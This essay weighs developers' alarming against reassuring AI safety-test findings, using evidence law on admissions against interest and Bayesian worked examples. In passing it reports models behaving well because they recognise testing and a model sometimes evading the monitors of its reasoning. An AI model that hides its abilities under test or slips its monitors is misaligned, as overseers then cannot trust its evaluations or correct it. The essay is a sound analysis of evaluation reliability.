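# Why reassuring and alarming results from AI developers' own tests deserve different credence

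## What do developers report about the dangers of their own models?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for danger before release. Their staff check whether a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misbehaves unprompted, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The company then publishes some or all of what it found. A published result is alarming if it shows that the model has a dangerous ability, behaves badly or has safeguards that fail, and reassuring if it finds that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the remaining risk is low. Many readers believe the alarming results more readily, even when both kinds come from the same company on the same day. Whether they are right to do so depends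 partly on how the companies arrive at their findings.

### What the tests look for

Developers label their tests differently but group them in similar ways. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has sections on "dual-use capabilities", "concerning propensities" and "abuse potential", which roughly cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how easily users can cause harm with it.

Capability tests concentrate on weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. AI research is included because a model that can do it could speed up the building of still more powerful models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in all three areas for the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. The biology tests include 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. In a hacking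 test, OpenAI's security staff had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the production defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In an AI research test, Astra scored 78% at tracking down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.

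Uplift studies are a more direct test of capability. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes them as measuring how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do. They need human participants and often laboratory time, so developers rely heavily on question sets instead.

Propensity tests check for deception, sabotage and disregard of instructions in a model that nobody has told to misbehave. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work, automated checks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model may behave well in such tests because it has recognised that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this now happens more often, and warned that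 dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections against misuse can be bypassed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the refusals, or have another AI system write them. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker can adapt over a long conversation and then try again, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, so the scores measure only one layer of protection.

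### How hard the tester tries

The result of a capability test depends on both the model and the tester. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. It includes writing better prompts, allowing more time, providing software tools, and testing a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse. With little elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities its testers did not see.

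Astra declines many sensitive biology questions, and the raw score doesn't distinguish these refusals from questions the model could not answer. The raw score can therefore understate Astra's ability. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success, which tends to overstate that ability, and compares both scores with a threshold based on human experts' performance.

| Biology test | Astra, raw score | Astra, refusals counted as successes | Expert threshold |
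|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra outperforms the experts on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Its raw score is well below theirs, but it surpasses them if refusals count toward its total. To its credit, OpenAI adopted the cautious interpretation and published both numbers, but nothing outside the company required it to do either.

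Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

### Where the results appear

Most findings reach the public in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Some companies call it a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as "essential information" on a model, including its known limitations and safety performance. Google DeepMind keeps its cards short and puts the full results in separate safety reports, according to its *Frontier Safety* page, while OpenAI's card for Astra runs to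 dozens of pages and comes with a one-page summary. Developers can revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in the month of its release, including a correction to scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

A few developers, including Anthropic, also publish periodic risk reports. Each report sets out the company's case about the danger from the company's models taken together, including those it uses only in-house, whereas a system card accompanies one release.

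Developers control when these documents come out and, to a large extent, whether they do. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, that a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, and that there was still none a week later. By July the card existed, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, included it in a comparison of seven developers, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The comparison credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4, with a high level of detail. The entry for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is "None". A reader who compares alarming with reassuring results therefore sees only the companies that publish something.

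### Three verdicts

Raw scores mean little to most readers, so developers report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards or limits on release. The *International AI Safety Report* counts twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Because reaching a threshold triggers these requirements, the developer has a stake in the result.

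Developers sometimes report that a model has reached a danger threshold they set, as OpenAI did for Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only the goal. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to meet this standard, based partly on the browser attack and a successful attack on the core of a hardened operating system. The evidence was not clear-cut, though. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

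More often, developers report that their model has not crossed a critical threshold. Google DeepMind's policy sets "critical capability levels" and a lower alert threshold for each. According to its February 2026 model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable of cyberattacks than its predecessor and has passed the alert threshold, but has not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind presents this as reassuring, while ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, classifies the same paragraph as "high severity" in its entry *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

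The remaining verdict, "cannot rule out", is harder to interpret. It means that the developer's tests do not show the model to be below the threshold, which is a weaker claim than that the model is above it. Anthropic gave this verdict for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer exclude this as it had for earlier models, so it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Several companies did something similar that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. One was OpenAI, which decided in July 2025 to "treat" ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

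Strictly speaking, a cannot-rule-out result is a statement about the tests. A developer may be unable to rule out danger because the model is strong or because the tests are not sensitive enough to tell, and the wording is the same in both cases. Sometimes the doubt is resolved quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. Less than four weeks later, it announced that Astra had the ability. The doubt has lasted much longer in biology. Fourteen months after its July 2025 decision, OpenAI still said that it would "precautionarily" treat its newest model as High and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

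OpenAI opens the same chapter of the Astra card by stating simply that the model "reaches" the High level for biology and chemistry, and qualifies this several paragraphs later. Someone who read only the opening would think the model had crossed the threshold, when the result was that OpenAI could not rule this out.

In a single document, OpenAI reported that Astra crossed the Critical line for hacking, that it could not exclude the High level in biology, and that the model fell below High for AI research. OpenAI's one-page summary, *Safety overview* (2026), is also mixed. Of its seven headline points, two are alarming (the hacking ability, and evidence that Astra can sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning), four report improvements on the previous model, and one describes new monitoring. The summary also offers some reassurance about the evasion, since the evidence comes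 largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. In November 2026, the card for the next release placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for AI research and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below it. A reader therefore cannot decide which results to believe by deciding which companies to trust. The same people, using much the same methods, produced both the alarming and the reassuring findings, so any difference in credence has to depend on the individual finding.

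### The conflict of interest

All of these findings come from companies with a stake in them. The developer picks the tests. For the Astra card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones. Its reasons look sound: in one of the old tests, for example, some versions of the model had picked up a clue to the answer from the name of a variable. The developer also decides how much effort goes into elicitation and what score counts as dangerous. The thresholds for OpenAI's new biology tests rest largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The developer then writes the public account of the results, and its leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership did this for Astra on the advice of an internal safety group, and Google DeepMind does it through what Google DeepMind (2025) calls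 "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An alarming result can also disrupt the developer's own work. After its August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, which it would not have had to do after a reassuring finding. Even if everything a developer reports is true, the record will be biased if its team looks a little harder for errors in unwelcome results than in welcome ones.

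An alarming result stands out because it seems to go against the interests of the company that published it, and readers treat it as a confession. When OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for AI research, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, offered "kudos to OpenAI for admitting this rather than dodging", though he doubted in the same review that OpenAI's precautions would be enough if it mattered most. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) presents the model itself as admitting that it "is better at hiding". Nobody says that a developer "admitted" its model was safe. A developer seems to gain nothing by calling a harmless model dangerous, but it has every reason to call a dangerous model harmless. So a reader who dismisses the reassuring results in a system card will often accept the alarming ones more or less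 at face value.

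## Why do courts trust statements that hurt the person who makes them?

A reader who accepts a developer's alarming findings but doubts its reassuring ones reasons much as judges have for at least two hundred years. People seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them, so a damaging statement deserves more trust than a flattering one. Lawyers often call such a statement an "admission against interest", but they use the phrase for two separate rules, and only one of them concerns whether the statement is reliable.

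### Two rules under one name

Both rules let a court admit statements that its ban on hearsay would otherwise exclude. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges distrust it because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the speaker may have lied, or misperceived or misremembered what happened, and the listener may have misunderstood. In court, the oath and cross-examination reduce these dangers.

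Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing side offers it against that party, whether or not it was damaging when made. The rule also covers companies, because it extends to what employees say about matters within their jobs. The usual justification is that a party can't fairly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Suppose a customer sued OpenAI for misrepresenting how safe Astra is. The customer could offer any sentence that OpenAI's staff wrote in the system card, and would probably choose a reassuring one. The rule treats alarming and reassuring sentences alike, so it gives no reason to believe one more than the other.

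The exception for statements against interest, in Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is based on reliability. It often applies to statements by someone who is not on trial, such as an accomplice. The drafters considered relaxing the requirements for absent speakers but kept "some particular assurance of credibility", according to their notes in the U.S. Code (2013). For statements against interest, that assurance is the harm that speakers do to themselves.

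### The conditions for a statement against interest

The speaker has to be unavailable, for example because they have died or refuse to testify. A court would rather question the person, and relies on reasoning about their motives only when it can't.

The statement must also threaten the speaker's money or property, weaken one of their legal claims, or expose them to civil or criminal liability. Embarrassment alone is not enough. The threat must be serious enough that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement "only if the person believed it to be true". It must also exist when the speaker makes the statement, because a speaker who could not foresee a later harm had no reason to be careful.

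This rule tests whether speakers believe what they say, and people can sincerely believe false things. The drafters answered that people check a damaging fact before they state it. That is plausible, but the rule still protects better against lies than against honest mistakes. Partly for this reason, the notes in the U.S. Code keep the requirement that the speaker have first-hand knowledge. A clerk who says "my firm cheats its customers" after reading it in a newspaper may lose the job over it, but the remark is no better evidence than the newspaper report.

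In criminal cases, the court must also find corroborating circumstances that "clearly indicate" a third person's confession is trustworthy. A false confession is an obvious way to get a guilty friend acquitted, especially if the person confessing is dead or out of reach. In 1994 this requirement applied only to confessions offered to clear the accused, but it now applies whichever side offers the confession.

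Until recently, most federal courts considered independent evidence when deciding whether a statement was corroborated, but some looked only at the circumstances in which the person spoke. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024 (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*), courts must weigh all the circumstances of the statement together with "any evidence that supports or undermines it". The committee note on the Federal Rules of Evidence gives the example of someone who confesses to a crime that another person is accused of. A judge should consider when and how spontaneously they confessed, what they stood to gain, and whether any evidence places them near the scene. Under the note, independent evidence is relevant but not decisive.

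The change was not very controversial. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2023) recorded that its members unanimously approved the draft for public comment and received only a few comments. A Colorado state committee has since voted unanimously for a similar change (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025).

### Why one admission does not vouch for the next

Most confessions mix damaging remarks with harmless or helpful ones, and *Williamson* settled how US federal courts should deal with the mixture. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving in a rental car, searched it with his consent and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. When the agent began to arrange a staged delivery,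 Harris said the story was untrue. He now said that Williamson had been driving ahead in a second car, had turned back, and had seen Harris's open trunk at the roadside, so a staged delivery would fail. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson.

Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge held him in contempt. The judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, reasoning that Harris had been confessing to a crime, and the jury convicted Williamson.

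The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment upholding the conviction. Six of the nine justices held that the exception covers only those remarks in a confession that are individually self-incriminating. Justice O'Connor, who wrote the main opinion, wanted the appeal court to examine Harris's remarks one by one, because nothing showed that either lower court had done so.

Two of those remarks illustrate the reasoning. When Harris said he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, he gave up his only possible defence to a charge of possessing it. That is the reason to believe him about the suitcase, but it does not extend to his claim that the cocaine was Williamson's. He gave up very little by adding that claim, and he may have expected to gain from it. Justice O'Connor pointed out, in a passage that only one other justice joined, that minor players often get shorter sentences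 if they help to catch the leaders.

A liar also has a reason to put the two remarks side by side, because true and damaging details make the rest sound honest. The majority called mixing falsehood with truth "one of the most effective ways to lie". Harris had just done this in his first account, inventing the dumpster in a story about real cocaine.

The majority concluded that being next to an admission "says nothing at all" about whether a remark is reliable. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, by contrast, thought that courts could accept every fact in a statement against interest, because the circumstances showed that the speaker was sincere. People who volunteer one damaging fact may well be more candid than average, but someone who volunteers it to get a self-serving remark believed would use the same words. Another scholar, Charles McCormick, proposed a compromise in which courts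 would accept neutral details that come with an admission and reject self-serving ones.

McCormick's compromise seems about right for a system card. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking makes it reasonable to believe the details of the browser attack, such as the 29 hours it took. That finding lends almost no support to OpenAI's other finding, that Astra was below the High level for AI research.

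Taking a statement apart can distort it, however. Justice Kennedy, who with two colleagues would have admitted more of these confessions, gave the example of a man who says "I robbed the store alone". Under the majority's approach, a defendant charged with the same robbery could use "I robbed the store" but not "alone", the word that would clear him. The majority accepted that judges must read each remark in context. "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds innocent, but it is damaging if the speaker knows it links him to Sam and Joe's conspiracy. Test scores also need context. Astra's score on virology troubleshooting is alarming only to someone who knows how much lower the expert threshold was.

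Justice Ginsburg and three others would have excluded everything Harris said, and they agreed to send the case back only so that the government could argue that the mistake had not affected the verdict. The police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum of 12 years in prison, and denying that he knew about it would hardly have helped. Admitting his part therefore did him little further harm, and it let him present himself as the junior partner. On this view, courts should trust an admission only if it leaves the speaker worse off than silence or denial would have. Similarly, a developer loses little by admitting that users can get past its model's refusals if thousands of them are about to find out for themselves.

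### "Otherwise why say them?"

Other courts have let juries hear the whole of a mixed statement, but have argued about what judges should tell them about its parts. The leading English case is *Regina v Duncan* (1981). Duncan had told a neighbour and the police that he had killed the woman he lived with. He could not explain why, but suggested that he must have lost his temper when she teased him. He did not testify, and the question on appeal was whether his remark about losing his temper could support a defence of provocation.

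The Court of Appeal decided that the jury should consider the whole statement, including the excuses. But it added that judges should usually tell jurors that admissions are "likely to be true (otherwise why say them?)" and that excuses deserve less weight. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, endorsed this direction in 1988 and again in 1995. In 1995 it added that excuses also deserve less weight because nobody has cross-examined the defendant about them. This reason applies whatever the defendant's motive. Excuses become more credible if they survive questioning, and the same should be true of a developer's reassuring finding that has survived testing by outsiders.

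In *R. v. Rojas* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the direction. Two brothers, Hugo and Miguel Rojas, were on trial for murder. According to a witness, Miguel had said "we just took someone down", but in a police interview he denied any involvement. The trial judge told the jury that admissions are often likely to be true, "otherwise why say them", and that excuses "do not necessarily carry the same persuasive weight".

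Justice Charron, writing for a unanimous court, did not dispute the common sense behind this. She noted that courts admit confessions because admissions against interest are likely to be true. Her objections were practical. It is often hard to tell which parts of a statement are admissions and which are excuses. A judge who explains the reasoning behind a rule of evidence may also confuse the jurors or intrude on their job of weighing the facts. Lawyers can make the common-sense argument in their closing speeches, where jurors will recognise it as argument. The court still upheld the convictions, because the trial judge had made it clear that the jury decides how much weight to give the statements and that a denial need only raise a reasonable doubt.

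The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Illes* (2008), decided on the same day, shows how a judge can get the direction wrong. Mihaly Illes was accused of shooting a fellow drug dealer in a van. The only other person there, Derrick Madinsky, testified that Illes had fired. In letters from jail, Illes blamed a female acquaintance, and later Madinsky, and he backdated two of the letters to mislead the police. None of the letters contained a confession, but the trial judge told the jury that they contained "admissions", and that the law "presumes" that incriminating parts of an accused person's statement are probably true. She also said that such a part could help the prosecution only if the jurors were convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it was true.

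The court ordered a new trial by four votes to three, partly because of this instruction and partly because the prosecution had failed to disclose evidence. The majority thought that the jury might have applied the presumption to anything in the letters that looked guilty in context. In one letter, Illes insisted that "nothing ever happened". This is a denial on its face, but the letter was to Madinsky, the only other person who could have killed the victim, so it also reads like a suggestion that they keep their stories straight. York University's *No More Duncan Instruction in Canada (so why say it?)* (2008) argues that jurors are supposed to read remarks in context, and that this jury would probably have convicted anyway. That may be right, but the jurors deliberated for four days and at one point reported that they were split.

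Someone reading a system card has no judge to defer to, so the worry about a judge's influence doesn't apply, but it is still difficult to tell admissions from excuses. Google DeepMind presented its paragraph on Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability as reassurance, while ConductAtlas logged the same paragraph as a warning. A reader who wants to give admissions extra weight first has to decide which it is.

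### When confessing pays

The rhetorical question in the Duncan direction sometimes has an answer, and the one courts meet most often is that the speaker wanted something from the listener. In *Williamson*, Justice Kennedy quoted the drafters' warning about confessions "motivated by a desire to curry favor with the authorities". He would have excluded the whole of a confession, including its most damaging parts, if the speaker had a strong motive to do this. He cited one appeal court that doubted a confession made after a promise of dropped charges or less prison time, and another that did not count a guilty plea as a statement against interest if the speaker had a deal to avoid punishment. Courts have usually accepted a confession if there was no promise and the police had warned the speaker that they could use his words against him. Harris's case was somewhere in between, because the agent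 had promised only to tell the prosecutor if Harris cooperated.

English courts are less ready to exclude a confession on the ground that the speaker hoped to gain from it. In a 1989 case, a heroin addict asked to see the police five days after his arrest and made admissions. His lawyers argued that he had wanted bail or credit for helping the police. The court let the confession stand because the statute on unreliable confessions covers only pressure or inducements from someone else. The jury decides what to make of the speaker's private motives.

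The other familiar answer is status. In *R v Z* (2003), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales heard the case of a burglar, Z, who said a man called X had forced him to commit the crime. Z testified that X had backed up a threat to Z's family by boasting of killing as many as three people. X's brother told the court that X "projects a gangster image" and that much of what he said was fantasy. Police did find a man's body in a car X had used, but a jury later acquitted X of the murder. The judges did not have to decide whether X had made up the killings, because they decided the appeal on other points, including the law of duress, on which the House of Lords later took a different view. Whether or not the boast was true, claiming to have committed murder can help a man frighten someone, even though few statements would damage him more if made to the police.

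*R v Jake Debonsu* (2025), in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, is a warning against using this explanation too freely. Debonsu was one of five young men in a car that rammed a motorcyclist from a rival gang's area. Others in the group stabbed the motorcyclist to death and killed one of their own by mistake. While awaiting trial, Debonsu said on the phone that he had carried a knife and had held back only because the others had already stabbed the victim. He knew that the prison was recording his calls. At trial he said that these were lies he had told to "up my credibility" because people were calling him a coward.

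The jury convicted Debonsu by ten votes to two. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge should have told the jury to disregard the admissions if they might have resulted from outside pressure. The court disagreed, because a man who lies to protect his image lies by choice, and the judge had been right to let the jury decide whether he had. In any case, the main evidence was CCTV footage. Debonsu's claim that he had only been boasting was itself self-serving, and he made it after the recordings had become a problem for him. Dismissing a company's alarming finding as hype calls for the same caution, because hype is a possible motive that also needs evidence.

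Some people confess falsely for no gain. In *R v Smith* (2003), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed Shane Smith's convictions for attempted rape and burglary, which rested on his confession alone. No forensic evidence linked him to the attacks, and neither victim could identify him. Two psychologists, one instructed by each side, had serious doubts about the confession, and testing showed that he was abnormally suggestible. By the time the court ruled, he had served his eight-year sentence. The case shows why a confession against interest still needs support from other evidence.

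### A checklist for test reports

With some adaptation, these rules give a reader four things to check before giving an alarming finding extra credence.

1. Was it against the developer's interest when the developer published it? The comparison is with what would have happened if the company had said nothing. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra does fairly well here, since the company paused some of its own work. A finding that outsiders were about to publish anyway does badly, and so does one that costs the company only a day of unflattering headlines.

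2. Does it come from people with first-hand knowledge? The staff who watched Astra attack the browser know what it did. The writer of a summary or a news story often doesn't, and the wording tends to harden along the way. Even within the Astra card, the opening of the biology chapter is firmer than the detailed account beneath it.

3. Does it stand up when taken separately? OpenAI's one-page summary admits that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring, then adds that testers had mostly told it to. The second part may well be true, and a reader can check it against the full card. But it is an excuse in the legal sense, and the admission next to it is no reason to believe it.

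4. Does other evidence support it, and does any undermine it? The security firm Irregular's tests support OpenAI's Critical finding, since Astra did far better in them than its predecessor. They also weaken it somewhat, since no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The 2024 amendment would have a judge count both.

The fourth check matters most for honest mistakes, which the other three do little to catch. Astra's perfect score at turning known browser flaws into attacks was alarming, and it came from the people who ran the test. Yet OpenAI suspects that the score is too high, which reasoning about the company's motives would not have revealed.

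A reassuring finding will almost always fail the first check, but it may be true. In Duncan's case the jury still had to consider the excuses, and in Canada an excuse that might reasonably be true can be enough for an acquittal. A finding that fails the check has to rely on other support, such as the quality of the test and whether anyone has repeated it.

### One statement, many audiences

The comparison with the law is imperfect. Courts rely on the speaker's motive because they can't question the speaker. An outsider who doubts a finding can ask the developer's staff about it, but usually can't make them answer.

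It is also unclear whose interest counts. Rule 804 refers to the interest of the person who made the statement, but a system card has many authors, and the same sentence can be against the interest of some and not others. An alarming finding might cost the company sales while raising the standing of the team that discovered it. It might also be risky for a junior researcher whose managers had hoped for a different result.

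The largest difference is the number of people listening. Harris was talking to one drug agent, and it was fairly clear what he stood to gain or lose. A developer that publishes a test result is addressing regulators, customers, investors, rivals and job applicants in the same words, and they want different things from it. A report that a model can break into well-defended systems may alarm a regulator and attract a company that wants its own software tested, so the same finding may be both against the developer's interest and in it. X's claim to have killed people could also both hurt and help him, but he could choose whom he told, and a company that publishes a system card can't. Rule 804 offers no method for weighing the harm against the benefit.

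## How much should a biased tester's report change a reader's mind?

Whether a statement benefits or harms its maker matters to a reader because it affects how often people would make the statement if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change a reader's mind. It is the chance that the developer would publish the report if the model were dangerous, divided by the chance that it would publish the report if the model were safe. A report that the developer would be equally likely to publish in either case has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however dramatic it is.

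Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, turns this ratio into a new belief. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

### An honest developer

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer's test flags 80% of dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. For now, the developer publishes whatever the test shows, so a flag leads to an alarming report (an "alarm") and no flag leads to a reassuring one (a "reassurance").

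The reader's starting odds of danger are 0.2 / 0.8, or one to four. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which raises the odds to two to one, a 67% chance of danger. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 safe ones, so 160 of the 240 alarms, or 67%, are right. A reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers the odds to one to eighteen, a 5% chance of danger.

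Even here, an alarming report is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 8, while a reassuring one divides them by only 4.5. This difference comes from the test's error rates, not the tester's motives. The test misses one dangerous model in five but wrongly flags only one safe model in ten. If it instead flagged 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, an alarming report would multiply the odds by 4.5 and a reassuring one would divide them by 8.

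The reader's starting point matters too. After the same alarm, someone who had put the chance of danger at 2% should raise it to only 14%, while someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to 89%. People who draw different conclusions from a system card may therefore still agree on how good its evidence is.

### Suppression and inflation

Now suppose that the developer turns half of its flags into reassuring reports, whether or not the flags are right. A company could suppress some of its alarms without lying by always publishing the lower of two defensible scores, like those for Astra on the tacit-knowledge test.

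The chance of an alarm falls to 0.4 for a dangerous model and 0.05 for a safe one, but the likelihood ratio is still 8, and an alarm still means a 67% chance of danger. This holds for any suppression rate *s* below 100%, because the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

0.8 × (1 − *s*) / 0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

Reassuring reports now include the cases where the developer suppressed a flag. A dangerous model gets a reassuring report with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and a safe one with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 0.63. Out of 1,000 models, 880 get a reassuring report and 120 of those are dangerous. A reassuring report therefore leaves a 14% chance of danger, nearly three times as high as without suppression.

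Trusting both kinds of report in full doesn't avoid this problem. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a blog post about car advertisements, gives the general rule that before seeing a piece of information, people should expect it to change their estimate by zero on average. Under suppression, an alarm arrives only 12% of the time. A reader who started at 20%, then moved to 67% after an alarm and to 5% otherwise, would end up at about 13% on average, less worried than they had reason to be.

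Inflation weakens alarms and leaves reassurances as informative as before, the opposite of suppression. Suppose the developer suppresses nothing but presents a fifth of its clean results as alarming. The opening of the Astra card's biology chapter was a mild case of this. The chance of an alarm becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for a dangerous model and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 for a safe one. The ratio drops from 8 to 3, and an alarm now means a 43% chance of danger. Most models are safe, so most clean results come from safe models, and 144 of the 152 extra alarms per 1,000 models are false. The ratio for a reassurance is 0.16 / 0.72, still 0.22, and the chance of danger after one is still 5%.

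So suppression spoils reassurances and inflation spoils alarms. A developer that does both spoils both:

| Developer's habit | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Chance of danger after an alarm | A reassurance divides the odds by | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes what the test shows | 8 | 67% | 4.5 | 5% |
| Suppresses half of its flags | 8 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
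| Inflates a fifth of its clean results | 3 | 43% | 4.5 | 5% |
| Does both | 1.9 | 32% | 1.4 | 15% |

An outsider rarely knows these rates, but can still use the model by averaging over the rates the developer might have. Suppose the reader thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or to inflate 40% of its clean results. The average inflation rate is then 20%, and an alarm means a 43% chance of danger, as in the table. The alarm should also make the reader more suspicious of the company. An inflating developer reports alarms more than twice as often as an honest one, so the chance that the company inflates its results rises from 50% to 69%.

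The reader also doesn't need to decide whether the developer is dishonest. Its staff might report everything truthfully but put so little effort into elicitation that the test flags only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Those rates are the same as under 50% suppression, so a reassuring result is equally weak evidence of safety.

### Which alarms get buried

So far the developer has suppressed true and false alarms at the same rate, so the alarms it reported neither lost nor gained weight. In practice, false alarms are probably easier to suppress. When staff rerun a test, a flag caused by a broken setup is less likely to recur than one caused by a real ability. A team that looks harder for errors in unwelcome results than in welcome ones will therefore drop a larger share of its false alarms than of its true ones.

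Suppose the developer buries 80% of false alarms and 40% of true ones. A dangerous model then leads to a reported alarm with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a safe one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 24, three times that of the honest test, and a reported alarm means an 86% chance of danger. This explains the intuition that a company wouldn't admit something so unwelcome unless it had to. But reassuring reports become weaker evidence of safety, with a 12% chance of danger after each.

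An alarm from a biased developer is stronger evidence than one from an honest developer only if false alarms are easier to bury than true ones. If true alarms are more embarrassing, or commit the company to more expensive safeguards, it may work harder to explain them away. If it buries 60% of true alarms and only 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 4 and an alarm means a 50% chance of danger, less than with an honest developer. I would guess that the first pattern is more common for obvious test failures and the second for results close to a capability threshold, where a developer can also adjust what counts as sufficient evidence.

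### When the reassurance weighs more

Enough inflation can make the reassurance the weightier report. To find the point where this happens, let *a* be the chance of an alarming report if the model is dangerous, and *b* the chance if it is safe. An alarm multiplies the odds by *a* / *b*, and a reassurance divides them by (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*). The reassurance weighs more when

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) > *a* / *b*

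Multiplying out gives *b* − *b*² > *a* − *a*², which is the same as *a*² − *b*² > *a* − *b*. As long as dangerous models lead to alarms more often than safe ones do, *a* − *b* is positive, and dividing by it leaves

*a* + *b* > 1

In the example, with suppression rate *s* and inflation rate *i*, *a* = 0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*i* and *b* = 0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9*i*. Their sum is 0.9(1 − *s*) + 1.1*i*, and it exceeds 1 when

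*i* > (0.1 + 0.9*s*) / 1.1

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and a reader starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer reports every flag, a reassurance shifts the odds more than an alarm does once the developer reports more than about 9% of its clean results as alarms. If it suppresses a fifth of its flags, that threshold rises to about 25%. A company that suppresses 20% of its flags and inflates 40% of its clean results raises an alarm with probability 0.72 if the model is dangerous and 0.44 if it is safe. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.6, which raises the chance to 29%. A reassurance has probabilities of 0.28 and 0.56, so it halves the odds and lowers the chance to 11%.

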